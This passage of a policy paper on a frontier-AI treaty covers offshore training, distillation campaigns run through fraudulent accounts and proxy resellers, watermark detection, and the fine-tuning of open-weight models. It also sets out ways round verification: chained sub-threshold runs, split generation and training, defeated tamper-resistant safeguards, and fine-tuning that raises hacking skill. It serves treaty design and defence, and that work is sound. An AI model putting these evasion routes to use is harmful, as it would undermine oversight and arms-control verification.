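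For AI models, the host should do more than cooperate, because it has most of the evidence. It should make its data centre operators identify customers and report their use, stop any run that lacks approval, and preserve the records. The home state should forbid its companies from training a frontier model anywhere, help the host's investigators find out who is behind an account, and make sure nobody keeps a copy of the model. A host that carried out the required checks but was deceived should not be in breach. The home state should not be able to use the host's agreement to the run as a defence.

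A drafter should not copy the chemical rule in full. In general, a party to that convention need not destroy weapons that it abandoned in a country outside the convention. A similar exception for AI would give developers a reason to train in countries outside the treaty. The home state's duty should apply wherever the chips are, which is a good reason to name offshore training in the text instead of relying on "manufacture" or "otherwise acquire". Host states should also promise not to help "anyone" do what the treaty forbids. The American analysis uses that word for the chemical convention's ban on assistance, and including it would avoid the NPT's gap over help to states outside that treaty.

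States outside the agreement may also want to rent chips from its members. Scher and colleagues would allow this in monitored facilities, and treat a ban on it as an optional extra. Allowing it seems the right default, because a customer in a monitored facility is easier to watch than one that has built its own data centre, and a state that can rent chips for permitted work has access it could lose. A ban makes more sense against a state that has already used rented chips for a forbidden training run.

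## Distillation from another model's outputs

A forgoing state that has neither a frontier model's weights nor enough chips to train one may still be able to question the model (the "teacher") and train its own (the "student") on the answers. To do this, the state needs hosted access to the teacher, a weaker model to start from and a modest number of chips. It receives only text, which looks much like the text any other customer receives.

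### From questions to a trained student

The developer first writes prompts in areas where its own model is weak, such as repairing software. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the reasoning if the provider shows it. It then throws out bad examples by running the code, comparing results with known answers or having another model score them. Finally, it trains the student on the remaining examples to predict the teacher's text token by token, as in other fine-tuning.

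Researchers in China have published distillation projects. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a November 2024 project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

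A developer can also use a teacher model without training the student to copy its answers. The teacher can grade the student's own attempts, and the developer then trains the student towards high grades. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The teacher can also write thousands of practice tasks for the student. A treaty that covered only training on a model's answers would miss both practices, so it should cover any use of a model's outputs in training, including grades and tasks.

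### What the student learns and what it does not

Distillation works best for skills that the prompts exercise and that the student is large enough to learn. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a small student with 3 billion weights on reasoning from GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it reached only 12% to 16%. The starting score is so low that part of the gain may come from learning how to set out an answer. Even so, the providers had released only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the experiment shows that hiding the full reasoning offers limited protection.

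A student model may learn some of its teacher's way of working as well as its answers. Using 128 examples, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measured which sentences in a piece of reasoning the student and teacher paid most attention to, and found that the two agreed more closely after distillation than before. This evidence is indirect, since two models can attend to the same sentence and do different things with it.

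Training on a stronger model's outputs does not always produce a better student model. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models can have trouble learning from reasoning written by much stronger ones, even when the reasoning is correct. In *TraceForge* (2026), rewriting the teacher's reasoning in a style more familiar to the student raised the student's scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points compared with training on the original reasoning, with the same questions and answers. A state therefore cannot assume that buying enough answers will turn a small model into a frontier model.

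Reuters likewise reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in a cheaper system. That may be enough for a state that wants one dangerous skill, such as finding flaws in software. A treaty that limits only average capability across many subjects would not cover such a model, so the limit should include separate tests for the skills that most worry the parties.

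### Why a computation limit misses it

Suppose that the student has 32 billion weights in use for each token and the developer has collected 10 billion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, one pass over the text takes

$$6 \times 3.2 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{10} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The distillation run's compute is about a fifth of the $10^{22}$ FLOP at which the draft by Scher and colleagues starts to require monitoring. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week. At that rate, the distillation run would take the cluster about 34 hours.

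Memory may be a tighter constraint. Ordinary training needs roughly 14 bytes per weight, so a student model with 32 billion weights in total needs about 450 gigabytes, well within the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes. If the model has a trillion weights, of which only 32 billion are active, training needs about 14 terabytes and exceeds the cluster's memory, unless the developer compresses the model and trains only a small set of added weights.

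Lowering the monitoring limit to $10^{21}$ FLOP would catch the run, but a single H100 can do that much computation in 12 days, so inspectors would have to approve a large share of the world's university projects. The teacher's computation would not help them either, because it runs on the provider's chips among everyone else's requests. A trillion-weight teacher with a tenth of its weights in use needs about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to write 10 billion tokens. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, the text would cost $150,000.

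The student's pre-training is far more expensive. With 20 trillion tokens it would take

$$6 \times 3.2 \times 10^{10} \times 2 \times 10^{13} \approx 3.8 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

or 2,000 times as much as the distillation, and nearly four times the draft's absolute limit. A state that had to pre-train within that limit could use only about 5 trillion tokens. But it can avoid pre-training altogether by downloading an open-weight model that somebody published before the agreement. The draft would then allow up to $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training, which is enough for about 520 billion collected tokens, though any run above $10^{22}$ would need the inspectors' approval. How far a state can get by distillation therefore depends heavily on which open-weight models are available to it.

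### What Anthropic and the US government report

In February 2026, Anthropic said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it made a similar accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collected both sets of figures in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

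| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long multi-step tasks |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

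If an average exchange produced 1,000 tokens, MiniMax collected about 13 billion, a little more than in the example above.

Anthropic says it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports by other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

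This is good evidence, because Anthropic has the logs and MiniMax's quick switch is hard to explain as ordinary use. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and it uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips. SCSP describes the counts as a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified. Under a treaty, inspectors would need to see the logs themselves.

The US government took up the accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios of the White House accused actors based mainly in China of using proxy accounts and getting around models' safeguards. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*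 (2026). The agencies named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, and said that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

The agencies also described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement" to it. This is a much stronger claim than saying the companies broke some terms of service. It is harder to support for DeepSeek, because Anthropic's count for DeepSeek is about a hundredth of its count for MiniMax, although DeepSeek may have relied more on other providers.

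### Checking the advisory's dates

The advisory's list is specific enough for outsiders to check. According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 is V3 with further training in reasoning, as the Center for AI Safety explained in its newsletter at the time. Most of the American models on the list came out after DeepSeek had released both.

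| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
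| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI released no models under exactly those names, and the agencies probably meant GPT-4o mini or the small versions of GPT-4.1.

DeepSeek released V3 0324, the version ITPro mentions, in March 2025 and a new R1 that May. Both could have used outputs from Claude 3.7. No version released by mid-2025 could have used outputs from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the list can be right only if the agencies also counted later members of the V3 family and gave the wrong end date.

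The agencies seem to have merged evidence from different periods under the names of DeepSeek's two best-known models. Their list therefore does not show that distillation from Claude, Gemini or Grok produced the version of R1 released in January 2025. It also gives little support to their complaint that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out distilled data. That figure comes from the original V3 report, which is older than most of the models on the list.

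These errors do not clear DeepSeek, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time for it to use them and Anthropic's evidence is separate. But they show why a treaty should require an accuser to give inspectors dated logs and name the exact version of the model involved. A wrong date in a formal accusation could defeat an otherwise sound case.

### China's reply, and how much distillation explains

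China's commerce ministry answered the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called distillation a neutral technique that companies worldwide use, including American ones, and said some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, quoted in Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026), said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

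The ministry is right that the technique is standard, as Anthropic and the three US agencies also say, but its reply does not address the false accounts. Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, though they made no concrete commitments.

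Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing is evidence against the American official's view. SCSP reproduces an index that combines more than 50 tests. On that index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up happened before or just as the campaigns in the advisory began, and the gap grew during their first year. But earlier distillation could explain some of the early gains, and the American models might have pulled further ahead without the later campaigns.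 SCSP warns that such data cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation.

More recent figures make the threat look more serious. SCSP puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163, and the three agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train K3. Even if they are right, Moonshot also had strong engineers and a lot of computing power. No state is publicly known to have reached the frontier by distillation alone, so a drafter should treat distillation mainly as a way to make a forbidden training programme cheaper and faster.

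A state can also be directly involved. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Inspectors should read such papers and patents, along with job advertisements and company reports. This evidence is easy to obtain, though researchers would presumably stop publishing such work once a treaty made the practice illegal.

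### Catching the collection

The provider has the best chance of noticing distillation while it is happening. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill, arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

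Counting each account's use is much less informative. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba. That is

$$\frac{28.8 \times 10^{6}}{45 \times 25{,}000} \approx 26 \text{ exchanges per account per day},$$

which is no more than a busy office worker might have. Even the combined traffic, at 1,000 tokens an exchange, was only about 640 million tokens a day. A rule that made providers report customers who buy more than a billion tokens a day would not have covered it. Providers therefore need a separate rule for groups of accounts that seem to be collecting training data, based on the total over several months.

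Resellers make it harder to link accounts. Chinese developers often reach American models through proxy services, which the three agencies call "transfer stations". Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Many people in China use these services because Anthropic does not sell to them, so using one does not prove that a customer is distilling. A treaty should require resellers of model access, like resellers of computing power, to identify their large customers.

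NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum rate and for subscriptions whose use is far out of proportion to their price. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their observations, since a large campaign may be split into small parts across providers. Under a treaty, inspectors could receive and match these companies' reports. This would work better than an arrangement among competitors, who may not want to tell one another about their customers.

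Neither Anthropic nor the agencies give an error rate for these methods, and even with a low rate, most flags can be false. If a provider has 100 million accounts and 25,000 of them are collecting training data, a detector that catches all 25,000 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag about 125,000 accounts, about 100,000 of them wrongly. The provider can reduce the number of false flags by looking for clusters of suspicious accounts, but some honest customers also send many similar prompts, for example to test a model before buying it. The provider should therefore ask who a flagged customer is before reporting them.

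The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. This is a weak defence. When Allouah and colleagues let the student model concentrate on the most useful of the altered answers, its accuracy was roughly 50% higher than when it trained on all of them equally. The altered answers also reach anyone the provider has flagged by mistake, which could be a serious problem for a hospital.

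### Finding the teacher's mark in the student

A provider can mark its text so that a student trained on it carries a trace. In one common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a random-looking number $R$ between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the server picks the token with the highest value of $R^{1/p}$. Suppose that one token has $p = 0.9$ and $R = 0.5$, and another has $p = 0.1$ and $R = 0.9$. Their values are

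$$0.5^{1/0.9} \approx 0.46 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.9^{1/0.1} \approx 0.35,$$

so the server picks the first. Over many choices, each token comes up as often as the model's probabilities require, and readers notice nothing. But the chosen tokens have unusually high values of $R$. Where two tokens are equally likely, the winner's $R$ averages two thirds, compared with one half in unmarked text. Anyone who has the key can check for this.

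In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a watermark on this scheme and found that it passes into student models. The students improved by 10% to 15% on school arithmetic whether or not their training text carried the watermark. The watermark can therefore help to prove distillation afterwards, but it does not prevent it.

A student's own text shows the mark only faintly. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, developed a more sensitive test that needs only the suspect model's answers. They feed the answers to a small clean model and calculate how its weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. They do the same with the teacher's text, marked once with the real key and once with each of many decoy keys, and remove the changes that unmarked models have in common. If the suspect never trained on the marked text, the real key should match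 it no better than a decoy does. With $M$ decoys, of which $m$ match at least as well as the real key, the probability of such a good result by chance is

$$\frac{1 + m}{1 + M}.$$

An inspector who wants a false alarm rate of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 decoys.

The team tried this on 1,200 student models trained on a marked teacher's mathematical reasoning. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of them when the mark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%. Compressing the student or training it further by trial and error did not remove the mark. Further training on unmarked text made the mark harder to detect from the student's answers, but it remained easy to find in the weights. A treaty should therefore let inspectors examine the student's weights, since questioning it through an interface may not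 be enough.

The results may not hold for frontier models, because the largest student had 8.2 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and the main tests covered only mathematics. The method also misses between a fifth and more than half of the distilled students, so a negative result does not rule out distillation. If the teacher only graded the student's work, there may be little or no marked text to find. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the provider must also have marked its text in advance. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic marks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, which is too late to help with the campaigns it reported in February and June.

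False alarms need more testing than they usually get. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026), which proposes a different watermark, reports no false alarms in ten clean models. Its statistical appendix notes that this result is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, an inspector would need about 3,000 clean models without a single false alarm, because

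$$0.999^{n} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000.$$

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) used 100 clean student models, which is better, but even if none were falsely flagged, a false-positive rate of about 3% would still be possible.

The risk of falsely flagging a clean model also depends on the key. In *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark*, one key flagged 18 of 30 clean models, although the average over many keys was fine. The guarantee in *Watermark Basins* is also an average over keys. A provider that uses one key for years should test that key on many clean models before anyone relies on it to accuse a state.

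Behaviour can also provide clues. A student may introduce itself by its teacher's name or repeat the teacher's characteristic phrases, but so may any model trained on enough AI-written text from the web. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) compares the models more carefully, calculating whether the teacher or the original student was more likely to have written each of the distilled model's sentences. Inspectors could use this method to see which skills came from the teacher, if the state hands over the original student. The state's training records would be better evidence, because they should contain the text collected from the teacher.

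### Bought logs, web pages and licensed teachers

A state could train on a frontier model's outputs without querying the model, by buying conversations that others have had with it. A reseller may have saved millions of its customers' conversations, and a foreign company may be willing to sell its own conversations with the model. The provider then sees only the original customers, who weren't trying to train a model. The treaty should treat buying such logs for training the same way as collecting them, and should require resellers to delete conversations they don't need to keep. Inspectors could find the purchase in payment records or the text in the training data.

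Published text is different because anyone who trains on a large collection of recent web pages will include some that frontier models wrote, and cannot reliably remove them. If enough of that text carries a watermark, the resulting model might test positive even though its developer never opened an account. Chang and colleagues' test shows that a model learned from marked text but not how its developer got the text, so a positive result should be a reason to inspect the training data. That data would suggest an accident if it contained a few marked pages scattered through a web collection, but not if it contained a million answers to systematic prompts.

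Developers often distil their own models, mostly to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. A holder state's company should remain free to do this. But it should not be free to send the smaller version to a forgoing state if that version is still above the line, since this would be an ordinary transfer. A forgoing state can distil its own lawful models, as long as the student stays below the line.

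Some providers allow other developers to distil their models. *TraceForge* used Qwen3.8-Max as a teacher because Alibaba's terms permit it. It also reports a version of its method in which Qwen writes all the final answers, so the student never trains on any text from Claude or OpenAI's models. This version performs about as well as the one that uses their answers. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled even includes GPT-oss-20b, and it is hard to justify calling that malicious extraction when OpenAI published the model under a licence that allows almost any use.

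Permission matters less under a treaty than between companies. If Alibaba's model were above the agreed line, Alibaba's consent would make the distillation lawful under its contract, but the distillation would still help a forgoing state get a frontier model. If the treaty exempted distillation done with permission, a holder government could have its developer license a model's answers to an ally, which could train on them without receiving any weights.

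### Scale, consent or purpose

A ban on all distillation would prohibit much ordinary research, including the Shanghai project with its 10,750 examples. It would also cover companies that distill their own models into smaller ones. A narrower ban could depend on how much text a developer uses, whether the provider agreed, or what the developer is trying to make.

| Case in a forgoing state | Limit of a billion tokens | Ban on distilling without consent | Ban on distilling to get a model above the line |
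|---|---|---|---|
| University trains on 10,750 answers | Allowed | Forbidden if the provider's terms forbid it | Allowed |
| Company collects 10 billion tokens through false accounts | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if inspectors can show the aim |
| Ministry buys 10 billion tokens under a licence | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden if inspectors can show the aim |
| Hospital trains a small medical model on 2 billion licensed tokens | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
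| Laboratory trains on web pages that include AI text | Hard to tell | Hard to tell | Allowed |

The model owner's consent is the worst basis for the ban, because companies could then decide by contract what a treaty forbids, and a student who breaks a website's terms would be in the same position as an intelligence service. False accounts are still useful as evidence, since a developer with an innocent project has less reason to hide.

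A limit on scale is easier to apply, and a limit of a billion tokens would leave plenty of room for research. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the Shanghai examples come to about 20 million tokens. But the hospital in the table would breach the limit even though its model is harmless, and a skilled team might get what it needs from less text by choosing it well. The limit works better as a trigger for a declaration. A developer that plans to train on more than a billion tokens from frontier models would have to tell the inspectors where the text comes from and let them test the resulting model.

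The ban should depend on purpose and result. A forgoing state would promise not to use a frontier model's outputs, from any source, to produce or try to produce a model above the line. The words "try to produce" would let inspectors act on a collection campaign before any training starts. The state also could not escape the ban by disputing whether it was manufacturing, acquiring or only receiving help. Purpose is hard to prove, but undeclared collection on the scale of MiniMax's would be strong evidence of it.

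This wording needs to be paired with a capability limit, because a limit on computation alone misses almost every distilled student. Adding the teacher's training computation to the student's could catch more of them, but then the university's 10,750 answers would turn a modest model into a forbidden one. Testing what the student can do avoids that and leaves most research alone.

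## Fine-tuning released models

When the agreement begins, a forgoing state may already have had a copy of a lawful open-weight model for years. If the state then trains that copy past the agreement's limit, it has a forbidden model that nobody sold to it, lent to it or lost. A provider can search its logs for customers who are distilling its model, but a developer that publishes weights has no comparable records, because the further training happens entirely on the user's machines.

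An agreement can apply when the developer publishes the model or when the state fine-tunes it. The stakes depend on how capable public models already are and how much fine-tuning can improve them.

### What anyone can download in late 2026

The strongest open-weight model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company posted its weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). The model it builds on has 2.78 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for any one token, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programmers' forum. Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion weights, in late October (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon's Ergo followed on 1 December.

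In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, and Ergo had 323, which put it 177 days behind. The true lag may be longer, since developers may have had private models at those levels before releasing any.

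A single index also hides large differences between skills. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot puts Kimi at 65.7% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The Korean post lists much wider gaps on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions (39.4 against 65.8), and on a test of rebuilding whole programs (31.5 against 65.0). In hacking, the research group Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the best open model of October 2026, was six to seven months behind, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public then.

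The gap also changes quickly. When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October, it was three points behind the leader on another index (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), presumably because closed developers had released stronger models in between.

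These lags give a rough idea of how long a ban that did not cover publication would delay a forgoing state. The state could keep every promise and still download a model as good as today's best after roughly three to seven months.

### How much further training adds

Much of the recent progress in post-training comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts at problems. In *DeepSeek-R1*, published in early 2025, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the pre-trained version of V3, which had received no post-training. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek later put the chip time for all of R1's additional training at about 147,000 hours, or about 5% of the 2.79 million hours used to train V3.

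OpenAI got a much smaller effect when it tried to make its own open model dangerous. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace et al., *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they chose tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web during training. For hacking, they used practice contests in which the model has to break into a test system. Both versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The biology version may have been slightly ahead of other open models.

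OpenAI treated this finding as a reason to release the model. The finding is good evidence about gpt-oss in 2025, but it doesn't establish how much fine-tuning can add in general. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss a great deal of reinforcement learning, so an attacker had less left to add than DeepSeek did when it started from a base model without any.

A 2026 case is less reassuring. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, the open-weight model that the company had published in July, with substantially more computation spent on post-training and with reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot has an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

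| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with hacking data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as published, without that data | 81% |

The increase took about three months and no new pre-training, and it was very uneven. On Moonshot's test of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, compared with 55.95% for K3. A model can therefore improve sharply in the one skill that an agreement is most meant to limit while its general ability stays roughly the same.

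K3.1 Pro is an imperfect guide to what a state could build from a download of K3. Moonshot made K3, knows its training data and has large clusters. According to the Korean post, Moonshot also removed hacking material from an intermediate stage of training, so it probably did more than add reinforcement learning to the published files. But a state with good engineers would start from the same pre-trained knowledge, which was the expensive part to produce.

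### Models built to resist

If developers could release models that nobody could usefully retrain, the ban would not need to cover fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build such a model in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the attacks achieved little. Qi and colleagues soon found, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), that small changes to an attack, even a different random ordering of the training examples, could defeat such protection.

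Leaving the dangerous material out of pre-training works better. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered hazardous biology. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what earlier defences could take. That attack needs about

$$6 \times 6.9 \times 10^{9} \times 3 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP},$$

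which a single H100 can do in about nine hours. A defence that lasts nine hours on one chip is worth having against an amateur, but a government can afford a thousand times as much. The filtered models could also still use the missing facts when somebody supplied them in the prompt.

Filtering training data seems to work better for biology than for hacking, because biology depends heavily on particular facts, whereas finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Moonshot's figures are consistent with this. Training with hacking data raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5%, a gain of 57 points, and leaving that data out reduced the gain by fewer than 10 points. The unfiltered version also shows how well the same base model can perform once someone adds the data back.

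### Counting operations

Scher and colleagues set their separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP on post-training to prevent large modifications of published models.

The limit does not reach most fine-tuning. A state that trains a model of 70 billion weights on a billion tokens needs

$$6 \times 7 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{9} = 4.2 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is less than a twentieth of the $10^{22}$ FLOP at which the draft requires a report, and less than a two-hundredth of the post-training limit. Under the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s perform $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days, so they would finish this job in about seven and a half hours. They also have enough memory, since training at 14 bytes per weight takes up 980 of the cluster's 1,280 gigabytes.

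Nor would the limit do much against a state that wanted to exceed it. The same cluster reaches $10^{23}$ FLOP in

$$7.3 \times \frac{10^{23}}{10^{22}} = 73 \text{ days},$$

and the draft leaves clusters of that size unmonitored. In defending this choice, Scher and colleagues calculate that $10^{24}$ FLOP, the limit for new models, would take two years, which they call somewhat impractical. They don't give the time for the post-training limit, and ten weeks is perfectly practical. A state that started such a run without reporting it would be in breach from the first day, but nobody would be watching the chips. Halving the permitted cluster to eight H100s, which the commentary mentions as a possible revision, would only stretch the run to 146 days.

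The draft's memory limit protects the largest models better than its FLOP limits do. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro fills about 1,390 gigabytes, so it does not fit on the unmonitored cluster. Training all its weights in the ordinary way takes 14 bytes each, or

$$\frac{14 \times 2.78 \times 10^{12}}{80 \times 10^{9}} \approx 490 \text{ H100s}.$$

A cluster like that belongs in a declared facility, where inspectors can see it. That protection does not extend to a model like Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up 550 gigabytes, and the state could train a small set of added weights in the remaining memory.

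The draft also applies its limits to a "training run" without specifying whether successive runs on one model add up. A laboratory could do twenty runs of $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, each starting from the last one's result, and argue that it didn't have to report any of them. Users of open models do something similar without intending to evade the limits, when one group publishes a modified version and another trains it further. The total should include all training since the original release, whoever did it.

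Reinforcement learning raises a further problem, since the model has to write its attempts before anybody can train on them. Writing takes about two operations per weight in use for each token, and training takes six. If the developer discards three attempts out of four, each token it trains on costs

$$4 \times 2 + 6 = 14 \text{ operations per weight},$$

and more than half of this is ordinary use of a model, which the draft permits. A state could do the writing in one facility and the training in another, then count only the second. The text should count both.

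### A share of the original computation

European law applies a relative test to companies that modify somebody else's model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a third of a fixed threshold. That threshold is $10^{25}$ FLOP for models in the highest risk class.

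The rule was written to decide who has to do the paperwork, and it makes sense for that purpose, because a firm that adjusts a model slightly should not have to document how someone else trained it. As a limit on acquisition, it would be far too generous. DeepSeek's additional training for R1 used about a twentieth as much compute as the original training, well under the rule's one-third threshold, yet it turned an ordinary model into one of the best reasoners of its time. The allowance also grows with the compute used to train the original model, so the most capable models could be given the most additional training. For the invented trillion-weight model, which took $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, a state could add $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, four times what the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for a new model.

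### Testing the result

A limit on capability applies to what the modified model can do, however little training it took. Governments already test open models for this. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from a British and an American government institute on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The institutes published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights.

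If an agreement had set its threshold at 60% on that benchmark, Kimi K3 would have been lawful in July. If further training raised its score on the benchmark as much as it did on Moonshot's own test, the resulting model would have been banned by October.

The three kinds of limit lead to quite different results in practice. The table assumes that the 70-billion-weight model took about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train.

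| Case | FLOP limits in the draft | A third of the original computation | Tested capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army trains a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens about software flaws | Allowed, with no report | Allowed | Forbidden if the result crosses the line |
| Company repeats DeepSeek's step from V3 to R1 | Near the limit | Allowed | Forbidden if the result crosses the line |
| Hospital trains the 70-billion-weight model on 300 billion tokens of medical text | Forbidden without an exemption | Allowed | Allowed if the result stays below the line |
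| Laboratory chains twenty runs of $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden if the result crosses the line |

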